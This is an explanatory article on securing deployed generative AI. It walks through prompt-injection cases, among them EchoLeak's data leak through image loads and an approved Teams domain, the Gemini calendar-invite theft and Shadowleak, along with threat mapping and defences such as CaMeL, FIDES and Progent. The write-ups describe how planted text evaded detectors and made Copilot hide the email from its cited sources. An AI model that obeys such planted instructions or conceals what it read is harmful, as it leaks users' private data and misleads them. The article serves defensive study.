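# Safeguards for deployed generative AI: resisting prompt injection, checking content for harm, and tracing answers to their sources

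## What the safeguards protect and why the model cannot protect itself

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies and public bodies now use these models in help desks, email clients and internal search tools. Many of these systems first look up relevant documents and give them to the model with the question, so that it doesn't rely only on what it learned in training. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

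The model alone offers few guarantees, so organisations that deploy it add safeguards. These include defences against instructions that outsiders plant in the text the model reads, checks that block harmful or confidential content, and records of the sources an answer is based on.

### One question, from index to screen

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, is a convenient example because its makers have described it in some detail. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a technical record in October 2025, and Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds engineering details. One sample question in the record is "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a UTR is a tax reference number).

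Before any user asks a question, an indexing step copies pages from the GOV.UK website into a document store, which the system later searches. The software leaves out document types likely to contain personal data, which cuts more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000. It then splits each page along its headings into passages, roughly 700,000 in all. Whenever an editor publishes or updates a page, the new version goes to the index, so anyone who can edit the site can add text that the model may read. For GOV.UK, those people are civil servants. Other document stores take in support tickets, product reviews, incoming email or web pages. These are untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the organisation or the user could have written or altered.

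A separate embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the UTR question arrives, the software first checks it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. The language model then sorts the question by type (a greeting, a request for advice, a question that government guidance can answer). The embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the search step finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it. A re-ranking step moves more current and relevant document types up the list.

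The software now assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will read. It contains the system prompt (the organisation's standing instructions), the retrieved passages and the user's question. GOV.UK Chat instructs the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and, according to DSIT, also asks it to ignore its training data. The model may still draw on that data, because the software cannot turn the training off.

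In the generation step, the model produces an answer token by token, and another language model pass checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice. In some systems the output also contains a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as send an email or query a database. GOV.UK Chat uses tool calls to choose how to respond to a question and takes no actions on the user's behalf. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that when a model can send mail or move money, planted instructions become a problem of authorisation more than of content. Finally, the app displays the answer with links to the pages it draws on and a reminder to check them.

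### Three failures

The model may follow instructions planted in the text it reads. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak data from the recipient's session without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed the email, as did a second control that removes suspicious links, and the data left through a Microsoft web domain that the security policy allowed. Researchers reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft patched it before publication. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which retells a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes three more email-borne leaks in the same product that Microsoft patched between September and November 2026.

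The model may also produce harmful or confidential content, sometimes with no attacker involved. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise draft and sent emails labelled "confidential", despite company policies that excluded them. Microsoft identified the bug on 21 January 2026 and began to roll out a fix in early February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The company told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is reassuring only if the permissions are appropriate, and security experts cited in John's (2026) *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* say that employees' existing permissions are often too broad.

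The system can also give an answer whose source nobody can establish. For example, the reply to the UTR question might link to a page that does not exist. Government Digital Service says its structured prompts help to avoid such "hallucinated hyperlinks". The problem is harder to spot when the link is genuine and the page states the claim, but the model produced the claim from memory. The reader sees nothing wrong until the guidance changes and the model keeps giving the old answer.

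### Who attacks and who is harmed

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of the research, describes the model's input as a triple $\langle s, u, d \rangle$: the system prompt $s$, the user's message $u$, and data segments $d$ such as retrieved passages, web pages and tool outputs. The attacker's text is in $u$ in a direct injection, where the attacker is the user, and in $d$ in an indirect one. According to the survey, model vendors rank the organisation's instructions above the user's message and say that retrieved documents should carry no authority. An injection succeeds when text from a lower-ranked channel overrides instructions from a higher-ranked one.

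A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make the model produce content that its rules forbid.

| Attack | Who attacks | Where the text enters | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user | The user's message | The deploying organisation, for example when its support bot recommends a competitor |
| Indirect injection | An outsider | A passage, email, web page or tool output | The user, and often the organisation whose data leaks |
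| Jailbreak | Usually the user | Usually the user's message | The public, and the organisation's reputation |

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to an indirect injection: a user with a legitimate task, the assistant, and an outside source that the assistant consults. The attacker's text is planted in the outside source, so a check on the user's message finds nothing. That text has no effect until retrieval brings it into the prompt, and Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) base a defence on this in *SearchInject*. Once the text is in the document store, however, it can keep working, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that one poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

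Researchers define jailbreaks and prompt injections differently. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, classify attacks by victim. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in an injection a bad actor works against the user. This leaves no obvious place for direct injection, where the user is the bad actor. Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks by mechanism and accept some overlap. For them, an injection must override somebody's instructions, while a jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training and can happen without a system prompt. Some attacks mix the two, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviews jailbreaks that arrive through the document store. DSIT uses "jailbreaking" even more broadly, for any case where a user gets output outside the tool's intended use, which includes much of what others would call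 direct injection. A team that buys a "jailbreak test" should therefore ask what the tester counted as a jailbreak.

A user's motive can affect their exposure to harmful outputs. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that the team found harmful outputs in internal testing, but that only people who deliberately tried to make the tool misbehave would see them. That reassurance doesn't apply to indirect injection, which targets ordinary users.

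### No boundary inside the model

In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, published an explanation by David C of why prompt injection attacks keep working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* starts from a comparison that many security engineers find natural. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and part of the input runs as a command. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries. They define the command first and supply the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction.

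A language model has no equivalent of that separate slot. The system prompt, question and passages reach it as one sequence of tokens, and in David C's words "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, the model uses that instruction, like the rest of its input, to predict the next token.

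A model can confuse data with instructions even when there is no attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client that is instructed not to act on requests inside emails. Asked to summarise a friendly message about a team event, the model sends the confirmation requested in the message. To measure the problem, the researchers put an unrelated question, such as what a group of crows is called, either among the instructions or in the data. If the output contains the word "murder", the model answered the question. Among the cases where the model answers the question when it is in the instructions, the separation score is the share in which it ignores the same question in the data. No model they tested scored high. The tested models date from 2024, so the scores give an early baseline but don't show how large the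 problem is today.

Developers mark the parts of a prompt with role tags, labels for system, user or tool text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine which role a model assigns to text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical text inside different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. In a case study on one open-weight model, they then tagged all of a short conversation as user text. Text written in the style of the model's own reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most. The tags therefore have some influence, but the style of the text, which the attacker controls,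 can outweigh them.

Changing how a model represents its input can make attacks less successful. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gave every token one of two internal representations, depending on whether it belonged to the instructions or the data. This lowered average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another, without any training against attacks. Some attacks still succeeded even though every token was unambiguously labelled from the first layer onwards, which suggests that labelling the data is not enough.

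Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the point into a theorem. Imagine the best possible detector, looking at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and guessing whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. With both equally likely, its error rate is

$$P_e^\star = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

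where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same representation and 0 if nothing tells them apart. Any overlap leaves some error. The weak spot is that, for the deeper layers where the model settles what to do, the preprint assumes the overlap and does not prove it. And the error could be tiny: a TV of 0.98 gives 1%. The argument rules out a guarantee under its assumptions, but it does not predict how often attacks succeed.

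In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". He concludes that a team should plan for attacks that succeed. If the model can call tools, the team should assume that an attacker could do as much harm as they could with direct access to those tools. If the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

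A design that enforces the separation outside the model, with ordinary software controlling what untrusted text may influence, would count against this view. Pant and colleagues exempt such designs from their theorem, and David C himself recommends safeguards that do not depend on the model. If these designs resisted determined attackers without making the system much less useful, prompt injection would become a manageable engineering problem, even though the model would be as easy to confuse as before. Narisetty and colleagues caution that most of the evidence for these designs comes from fixed lists of attacks. A gate on tool calls would also not protect the recruiter, because the damage in that case is the score itself.

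### How to read the test results

Attack success rate, false positive rate and utility recur in the evidence on safeguards. For example, an email assistant might have an injection detector, a separate classifier that looks for planted instructions before the main model acts. If a team sends the assistant ten emails with planted instructions and three achieve what the attacker wanted, the attack success rate is 30%. If the detector blocks two of ten harmless emails, the false positive rate is 20%. If the assistant completes eight of ten legitimate tasks with the detector switched on, utility is 80%. If it completes nine without the detector, the detector lowers utility by ten percentage points.

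Each of these figures can mislead on its own. A detector that blocked every email would bring the attack success rate to zero but make the assistant useless. The false alarm rate depends on which harmless items are tested. The detector in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) wrongly flagged 51.9% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless items, including security papers that quote an attack. The success rate for a single email also understates the risk from repeated attempts. If each hostile email has an independent 30% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends ten will get at least one through about 97% of the time.

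The measured attack success rate also depends on how the attacks were chosen. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, written without knowledge of the defence, and reports the average success rate over that list. An attacker cares about the highest probability of success over every text they could plant, which Damianakis and Psounis write as a maximum. They put the number of possible 50-token texts at around $10^{250}$, so no list comes close to covering them. An adaptive attack searches for that maximum by revising the text in response to the particular defence it faces, and its success rate can be far higher than a static test's. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, and raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

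## Mapping the system and deciding what must not happen

An attack success rate depends on what counts as a success, so a team has to define a successful attack before it chooses or tests safeguards. To do so, it needs to map who can get text into the model's input, what private data the model can reach, and how the model can send information out or act on other systems.

An imaginary housing association, a non-profit landlord, gives its staff an assistant for questions about repairs, rent and tenancies. Staff ask it 10,000 questions a day. The search step adds five passages to the prompt for each question, so the model reads 50,000 passages a day. They come from policy manuals, tenants' emails and selected web pages. The assistant can also look up tenancy records and draft emails, but only staff can send them.

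### Three lists

The team first lists every source the model reads and who can write to each one. Anyone who knows the address can write to the tenants' mailbox, for example. Where text is stored doesn't reliably show who wrote it. A tenancy record is in the association's own database, but its notes may include a paragraph that a housing officer pasted from a tenant's email. The list therefore also includes tool outputs, attachments, file names and any other field that the software copies into the prompt.

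The next item to list is the private data the assistant can reach, meaning everything the software could put in the prompt, whatever the user asked for. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes what an attacker could have taken from Microsoft 365 Copilot: the whole chat history, any files or messages Copilot had fetched, and details already in the conversation, such as the user's name. The list should also show whose permissions the assistant uses. Suppose an officer manages 40 homes, but the assistant searches tenancy records through an account that can open every tenant's record. A planted instruction could then reach all of those records through that officer's question.

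Finally, the team lists every way that information or actions can leave the system. Links and images in answers are easier to miss than emails and other tool calls. A web address can carry data, and a browser contacts that address when it loads an image. A query to an outside search engine can also carry data. Some of these exits are invisible from the organisation's own network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail and the web. The provider's servers sent the request that carried the stolen data, so a company that monitored only its staff's browsers and computers could have missed it. The researchers who found Shadowleak reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

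For the housing association, the lists fit in one table.

| Part of the system | Who writes the text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy manuals | Policy staff | Little or none | None |
| Tenants' emails | Anyone who can send an email | Complaints, health and money problems | None |
| Selected web pages | Site owners, and visitors if the site takes comments | None | None, if the software reads stored copies |
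| Tenancy records | Staff, who sometimes paste in tenants' words | Addresses, arrears, safety warnings | None, because the assistant can only read them |
| Draft emails | The model | Whatever the model includes | To the recipient, once a member of staff sends the draft |
| Answers on screen | The model | Whatever the model includes | To an outside server, if the browser loads an image or the user clicks a link |

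### Why the combination is dangerous

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's article, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. An attacker uses the malicious text to instruct the system to send out the private data. Willison says he had already seen this kind of attack in a dozen products.

A leak path therefore needs one item from each list. If an outsider can write to $U$ sources, the assistant can reach $P$ stores of private data and there are $C$ ways out, the number of possible leak paths is

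$$L = U \times P \times C.$$

The housing assistant has three sources that may contain an outsider's text (emails, web pages and the notes in tenancy records), two stores of private data (emails and tenancy records) and two ways out (drafts and on-screen answers). Combining one of each gives 12 paths. If the screen stops showing links and images that the model wrote, six remain. If the assistant also loses the ability to draft emails, none remain. Adding a live web search to the original setup would create a third way out and bring the total to 18. The count doesn't measure how likely a leak is, but it does show how much work one new connection can add.

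Removing any one of the three ingredients stops this kind of theft, but the drawbacks and remaining risks differ. Without untrusted content, no outsider can give the model instructions, but the association would lose the answers that depend on tenants' emails. If the model has no access to private data, an attacker who takes control of it has nothing to steal but can still make it draft something false. If the model has no way to send data out, the outsider receives nothing, though a manipulated model might still show an officer a tenancy record that the officer is already allowed to open.

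However, a path still belongs on the map unless it has been removed completely. A filter that catches most suspicious links makes a path harder to use but doesn't remove it.

An attack can cause harm without access to private data or a way to send data out. If a hostile email makes the assistant misstate the rules on rent arrears, an officer may send a tenant the wrong notice. This path runs from the email to the assistant's answer to the officer's decision, and cutting off every outside connection would not block it. The team should mark such paths too, along with those that involve no attacker, such as a permissions error that exposes a confidential file.

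### Choosing unacceptable outcomes, controls and tests

A tester can look for "the assistant puts one tenant's address in a draft to somebody else", but "a data breach" is too vague to test. The people who would answer for the harm, such as the head of housing and the data protection officer, should decide which events are unacceptable. Engineers can tell them what each control would cost.

At the association's volume of questions, an error in one answer out of 10,000 happens about once a day. The association might tolerate a slightly outdated repair deadline, which an officer will probably notice and correct. But if the error reveals the new address of a tenant who has fled a violent partner, even one case is unacceptable. A low attack success rate is not enough here, and the team needs a control that works even when an attack on the model succeeds. For example, ordinary software could keep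 protected addresses out of the prompt.

The team then gives each path a control and a test. Here are four from the housing association's list.

| Path | Decision | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile email → tenancy record → link or image on screen | Never | The interface removes every link and image that the model wrote | Put a harmless test link and image in an answer and check that neither appears |
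| Hostile email → another tenant's record → draft email | Never | The software sets the recipient and loads only that tenant's record | Create two fictional tenants, request drafts to one and search them for the other's details |
| Hostile web page → false policy advice → officer's decision | Tolerable at a low, measured rate | Policy answers draw only on the manuals | Add false rules to a test copy of the web pages and count the answers that repeat them |
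| Permissions error → confidential file on screen | Never | The search step checks the user's permissions | Log in as a junior officer and ask about a restricted test file |

In the first test, the tester writes the link directly into an answer, as if an attack had already succeeded, and checks whether the interface removes it. The result doesn't depend on how inventive the tester's attacks are, which is a large advantage because static tests can mislead badly. The test on false policy advice lacks this advantage because its result depends on which false rules the tester plants and how they are worded.

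### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

On the map, the untrusted source was the employee's inbox. The private data was whatever Copilot could retrieve for that employee, including files, internal sites and Teams chats. The data could leave through an image in Copilot's answer, which loaded automatically when the answer was displayed.

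According to *EchoLeak*, Microsoft's injection detector missed the email because the text looked like an ordinary request addressed to a human reader, and the link filter did not recognise one way of writing links. The security policy blocked images from unknown domains, but its approved list included a Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, and that service passed the data to the attacker.

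Microsoft could have cut the path in three places:

- **At the entrance**, by keeping email from outside senders out of retrieval. Users would lose answers based on that email. Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts.
- **In the middle**, by never putting outside email and internal files in the same prompt. Copilot could still summarise a customer's email but could not compare it with an internal contract.
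- **At the exit**, by refusing to load any image whose address the model wrote. This probably costs users least, and it would have blocked the automatic leak whatever the email said. Links would need the same treatment, since a user might click one.

*EchoLeak* also suggests tagging external text and instructing the model to give it no authority. That might help, but the experiments on role tags give little reason to rely on it.

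Two details in Ravia's account should worry a team that relies on what users can see or change. The researchers got Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on a range of topics, so the attack did not depend on a user asking one particular question. They also made Copilot leave the email out of the sources it mentioned, so an answer's references are poor evidence of what the model read.

Ravia says that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack, so customers who kept using Copilot could not cut the path themselves. A buyer of a finished product should therefore ask the vendor where it cuts each path, and treat any path without an answer as open. Adir Gruss of Aim Security, the company that found the flaw, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and that a lasting fix would require a fundamental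 redesign of AI agents. Aim has a commercial interest in that view because it sells protection for such systems. But a vendor could have closed this particular leak by cutting the exit, without redesigning the agent.

### The Gemini calendar flaw

In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported a flaw in Google's assistant Gemini that followed the same pattern but leaked data by a different route. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) explains that Gemini reads the titles, descriptions, attendees and times of calendar events to answer routine questions about a user's schedule. Anyone who can send an invitation can write in its description, and Miggo planted its instructions there. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attack created a new calendar event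 that leaked summaries of the victim's private meetings. Google had mitigated the flaw by the time Miggo published its report.

The untrusted source was the invitation's description, the private data was the rest of the calendar, and the way out was Gemini's ability to create events. A filter for suspicious links or images would have had nothing to remove, because the data left through an ordinary calendar feature. A team that lists only internet connections as ways out would miss this path, so the list should include any place where the assistant can write and an outsider can read.

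Google could have blocked the attack at the start by hiding an invitation's description from Gemini until the user accepted it, although an attacker could also put instructions in the title. Blocking it in the middle would be awkward because Gemini has to read the calendar to answer questions about it. At the last step, Gemini could have asked the user to approve the full text and visibility of each new event. It could also have made every event it created visible only to the user, which would have kept the summary from the attacker even if the user approved events without reading them.

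### What the published frameworks ask for

The best-known frameworks can help the housing association with different parts of its procedure. The Generative AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, is voluntary guidance that describes twelve risks and suggests actions to manage them. It covers direct and indirect prompt injection under information security, and suggests red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to see how well a system resists it. An auditor could check whether a team did this, but the profile sets no attack success rate at which a system fails, so the team still needs its own list of unacceptable outcomes.

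OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's page for the 2026 edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, is dated 3 August 2026. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means that a system can do more than it should.

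OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it drew on thousands of real incidents for this edition, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few of the recorded incidents involve prompt injection. Prompt injection seems to rank first more because of practitioners' judgement than because of the incident count. That judgement may still be sound, because victims of an attack like EchoLeak have little to report. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert opinion and the incident record match most closely on excessive agency.

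The OWASP ranking is a poor guide to any single system. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that improper output handling fell to tenth place in 2026, yet weak control of Copilot's output let data out in the EchoLeak attack. Category numbers also change between editions. The paper *EchoLeak* used the 2023 edition, where output handling was number two and excessive agency number eight. An audit file should therefore give the category's name and the edition's year. The OWASP guide offers attack scenarios and mitigations for each category, but a team can't judge whether a system passes on prompt injection until it has decided which event would count as a failure.

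ETSI, a European standards body, comes closest to requirements that an auditor can check. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, April 2025) has 13 core principles, which expand to 72 trackable ones (ETSI, 2025). A European Standard with the same title, EN 304 223, succeeded it in December 2025, and a team starting now should use that version. In both, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

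Several requirements in EN 304 223 match steps in the mapping procedure. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and their connections, so an auditor could pick any connection in the live assistant and check that the inventory lists it. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and the auditor can compare these with what the tenancy database allows. The team must revisit its threat analysis whenever it introduces or updates a setting, and a change log would show whether it did. The organisation that runs the system must test it before deployment and log system and user actions, whether or not the law also requires logs. The standard recommends, but does not require, using independent testers and analysing the logs.

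The standard is weaker on prompt injection. Its threat-modelling provision gives three examples of AI-specific attacks, all of which concern training data. Indirect prompt injection appears by name only in the introduction, so a team could cover every example in its threat model without considering malicious instructions in an email. Another provision requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" without specifying which attacks, how many attempts or what failure rate. Adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, so no team could honestly claim to meet that requirement in full. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain after a team has applied its controls.

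Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned to accompany the voluntary code behind TS 104 223, offers British teams practical scenarios and sample solutions. The housing association would still have to set its own pass mark for each path, such as no request to an outside server in any run of the link test.

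## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Some controls keep working after an attacker has taken over the model. The simplest are ordinary permissions and limits on what the user interface can load. More elaborate designs put conventional software between the model and its tools to control which actions go ahead.

### Permissions

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that each program should have only the access its task requires. The housing assistant should therefore search tenancy records with the officer's permissions, so that a planted instruction can reach only the records of the 40 homes the officer manages. However, when an officer covers for a sick colleague, the assistant can't find the colleague's records, so somebody needs to be able to grant temporary access quickly.

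The rule applies to tools as well. In a simple automatic version, the model lists the tools a request needs before it reads any untrusted text, and the system removes the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested this "tool filter" on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. For an agent (a model that makes a series of tool calls to complete a task) built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the filter cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, explain that some attacks get through because the filter either removes a tool or leaves it fully available, so if the user wants to send an email, the attacker can use the same tool to send one.

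David C recommends a stricter rule, taken from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While the assistant reads a tenant's email, it may do only what that tenant could do, such as look up their own repairs, and while it reads a stranger's web page, it may do almost nothing.

A prompt often contains text from several people. The natural extension is to allow only the actions that all of them could take:

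$$A = A_{\text{user}} \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n,$$

where $A_{\text{user}}$ is the set of actions open to the user and $A_i$ is the set open to whoever wrote passage $i$. One stranger's passage is enough to remove nearly everything. The housing assistant reads five passages per question. If one passage in ten contains an outsider's text, and the passages are independent, about 41% of questions ($1 - 0.9^5$) would lose access to the tenancy records.

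Costa and colleagues tested a similar rule, which barred their agent from taking consequential actions once untrusted text had entered the conversation. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 84% to 42%, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings. The drop was largest for messaging tasks, from 93% to 20%. Completion of travel tasks did not fall, because the policy let the agent use many travel tools after reading untrusted text, as long as no confidential data left the system.

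### Links, images and approvals

The interface can refuse to load any image whose address the model wrote, and display only links that the software took from the document store. It should compare the whole address, not just the domain, because the EchoLeak data left through an approved domain. The assistant then can't show a diagram from the web or link to a useful page that the search step didn't retrieve. This would matter little to housing officers, who mostly need text and a link to the manual, but much more to users of a shopping assistant.

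A more general safeguard is human confirmation, where the assistant asks a person before it sends or deletes anything or makes a payment. But people who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and warn that attackers can also manipulate the person who approves.

Suppose housing officers request 500 drafts a day, and one hostile draft appears in a month of 20 working days. Officers should then refuse one draft in 10,000, and few people would stay alert for something that rare. The association can make officers more likely to catch it by asking them to confirm only unusual actions, such as an email to an address that isn't in the tenancy record. The software, not the model, should fill in the recipient and the full text on the confirmation screen, since a manipulated model could describe a hostile action as a routine one.

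### How CaMeL works

David C's rule costs so much because the model that reads untrusted text is also the one that acts. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines a similar split with software that tracks data. It handles a request in five steps:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but no untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and where each result goes.
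2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the results of tool calls in variables, and the planning model doesn't see their contents.
3. When the program needs something from a piece of untrusted text, such as the date in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to each value. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the tag records where the value came from and who may read it.
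5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the call's inputs with a security policy. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter stops it or asks the user to approve it.

A planted instruction can change the values the program handles, but it cannot add a step to it. This is roughly the separation that parameterised queries give a database, and it does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

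To use CaMeL, a team has to rebuild its existing agent around the interpreter. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which raises the cost of every request.

### One reply to a tenant

Suppose an officer asks the housing assistant to draft a reply to Ms Ahmed's latest email and tell her how long the association has to fix the problem. The email reports damp, but somebody else wrote it in her name. It also contains hidden text meant to make the assistant add a neighbour's address to the reply and send it to an outside mailbox.

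Under a design like CaMeL, the planning model never sees the email. From the officer's request alone, it writes this program:

1. Fetch the latest email from Ms Ahmed.
2. Fetch her email address from her tenancy record.
3. Ask the reading model which of eight repair types the email describes.
4. Look up the deadline for that type in the policy manual.
5. Ask the reading model to write a reply, using the email and the deadline.
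6. Create a draft to the address from step 2.

When the software combines two values, it has to work out a tag for the result. Costa and colleagues give the standard rule. If $W(x)$ is the set of people who could have written $x$, and $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read it, then

$$W(xy) = W(x) \cup W(y), \qquad R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

Anyone who could have influenced either part could have influenced the whole, and only people allowed to read both parts may read the whole. The tags for Ms Ahmed's reply are as follows.

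| Value | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone | Staff and Ms Ahmed |
| Recipient's address | Staff | Staff and Ms Ahmed |
| Repair type | Anyone | Staff and Ms Ahmed |
| Deadline | Anyone, because the email determined which deadline the software looked up | Staff and Ms Ahmed |
| Text of the reply | Anyone | Staff and Ms Ahmed |

The association's policy allows a draft only if nobody but staff has influenced the recipient's address and the recipient is allowed to read everything in the text. This draft meets both conditions. The hidden text may well fool the reading model, but that model has no tool for opening the neighbour's record, and the program contains no step that opens it. The recipient's address comes from the tenancy record, so the email can't change it. If the program had used the neighbour's record for some other reason, only staff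 would have been allowed to read the reply, and the interpreter would have stopped the draft.

The attacker can still make the reading model choose the wrong repair type, and therefore the wrong deadline. They can also insert a false statement into the reply, for example that the association accepts liability for the damp. Only an officer who reads the draft carefully will catch it.

A small change to the request makes the design fail. If the officer asks the assistant to do whatever Ms Ahmed requests in her email, the planning model can't write the program without reading the email.

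### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses the same kind of labels but doesn't fix the whole plan in advance. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and can see trusted results, such as the sender's address on an email, so it can change its plan in response to them. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if showing it to the planning model would make the conversation less trustworthy.

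FIDES can restrict the model that reads untrusted information to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. When a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar event if it finds one, the planner needs to know only whether there is a request. A free-text answer could carry a new instruction to the planner, but a yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries three bits. The organisation decides whether that is little enough to trust. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so their results don't show how well the feature works.

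Progent, the system from Shi and colleagues, uses rules instead of labels. It checks the tool name and inputs of each call against these rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the reply to Ms Ahmed, the rules might let the assistant read her emails, open her tenancy record and create a draft addressed to her.

A language model writes these rules from the user's request before it has seen untrusted text, and it can propose changes as the agent learns more. Progent then uses a solver, a program that answers logical questions, to compare the calls allowed by the new rules, $A(P')$, with those allowed by the old ones, $A(P)$. If $A(P') \subseteq A(P)$, the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval from a person or an automatic setting, so an attacker who fools the rule-writing model can't widen the agent's permissions without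 that approval.

A team can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it, which is a major practical advantage over CaMeL and FIDES. But as Narisetty and colleagues point out, Progent doesn't track where the inputs to a tool call came from. If the rules let the housing assistant open a neighbour's record and write to Ms Ahmed, Progent won't detect the neighbour's details in the email to her.

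### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) presents 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The three designs appear to resist attacks very well, but their results on utility are more mixed.

| Design | Model | Attacks without and with the design | Utility without and with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | OpenAI's o3 | With CaMeL, no successes among the attacks it is meant to stop | 84% and 77% |
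| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 and 0 successful attacks | 84% and 50%, with no attack present |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% attack success | Reported as maintained |

The CaMeL figures are those that Narisetty and colleagues cite. The models and scoring differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. FIDES in particular depends on how well the planning model handles variables. Its utility on travel tasks was 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, and 41% with GPT-4o.

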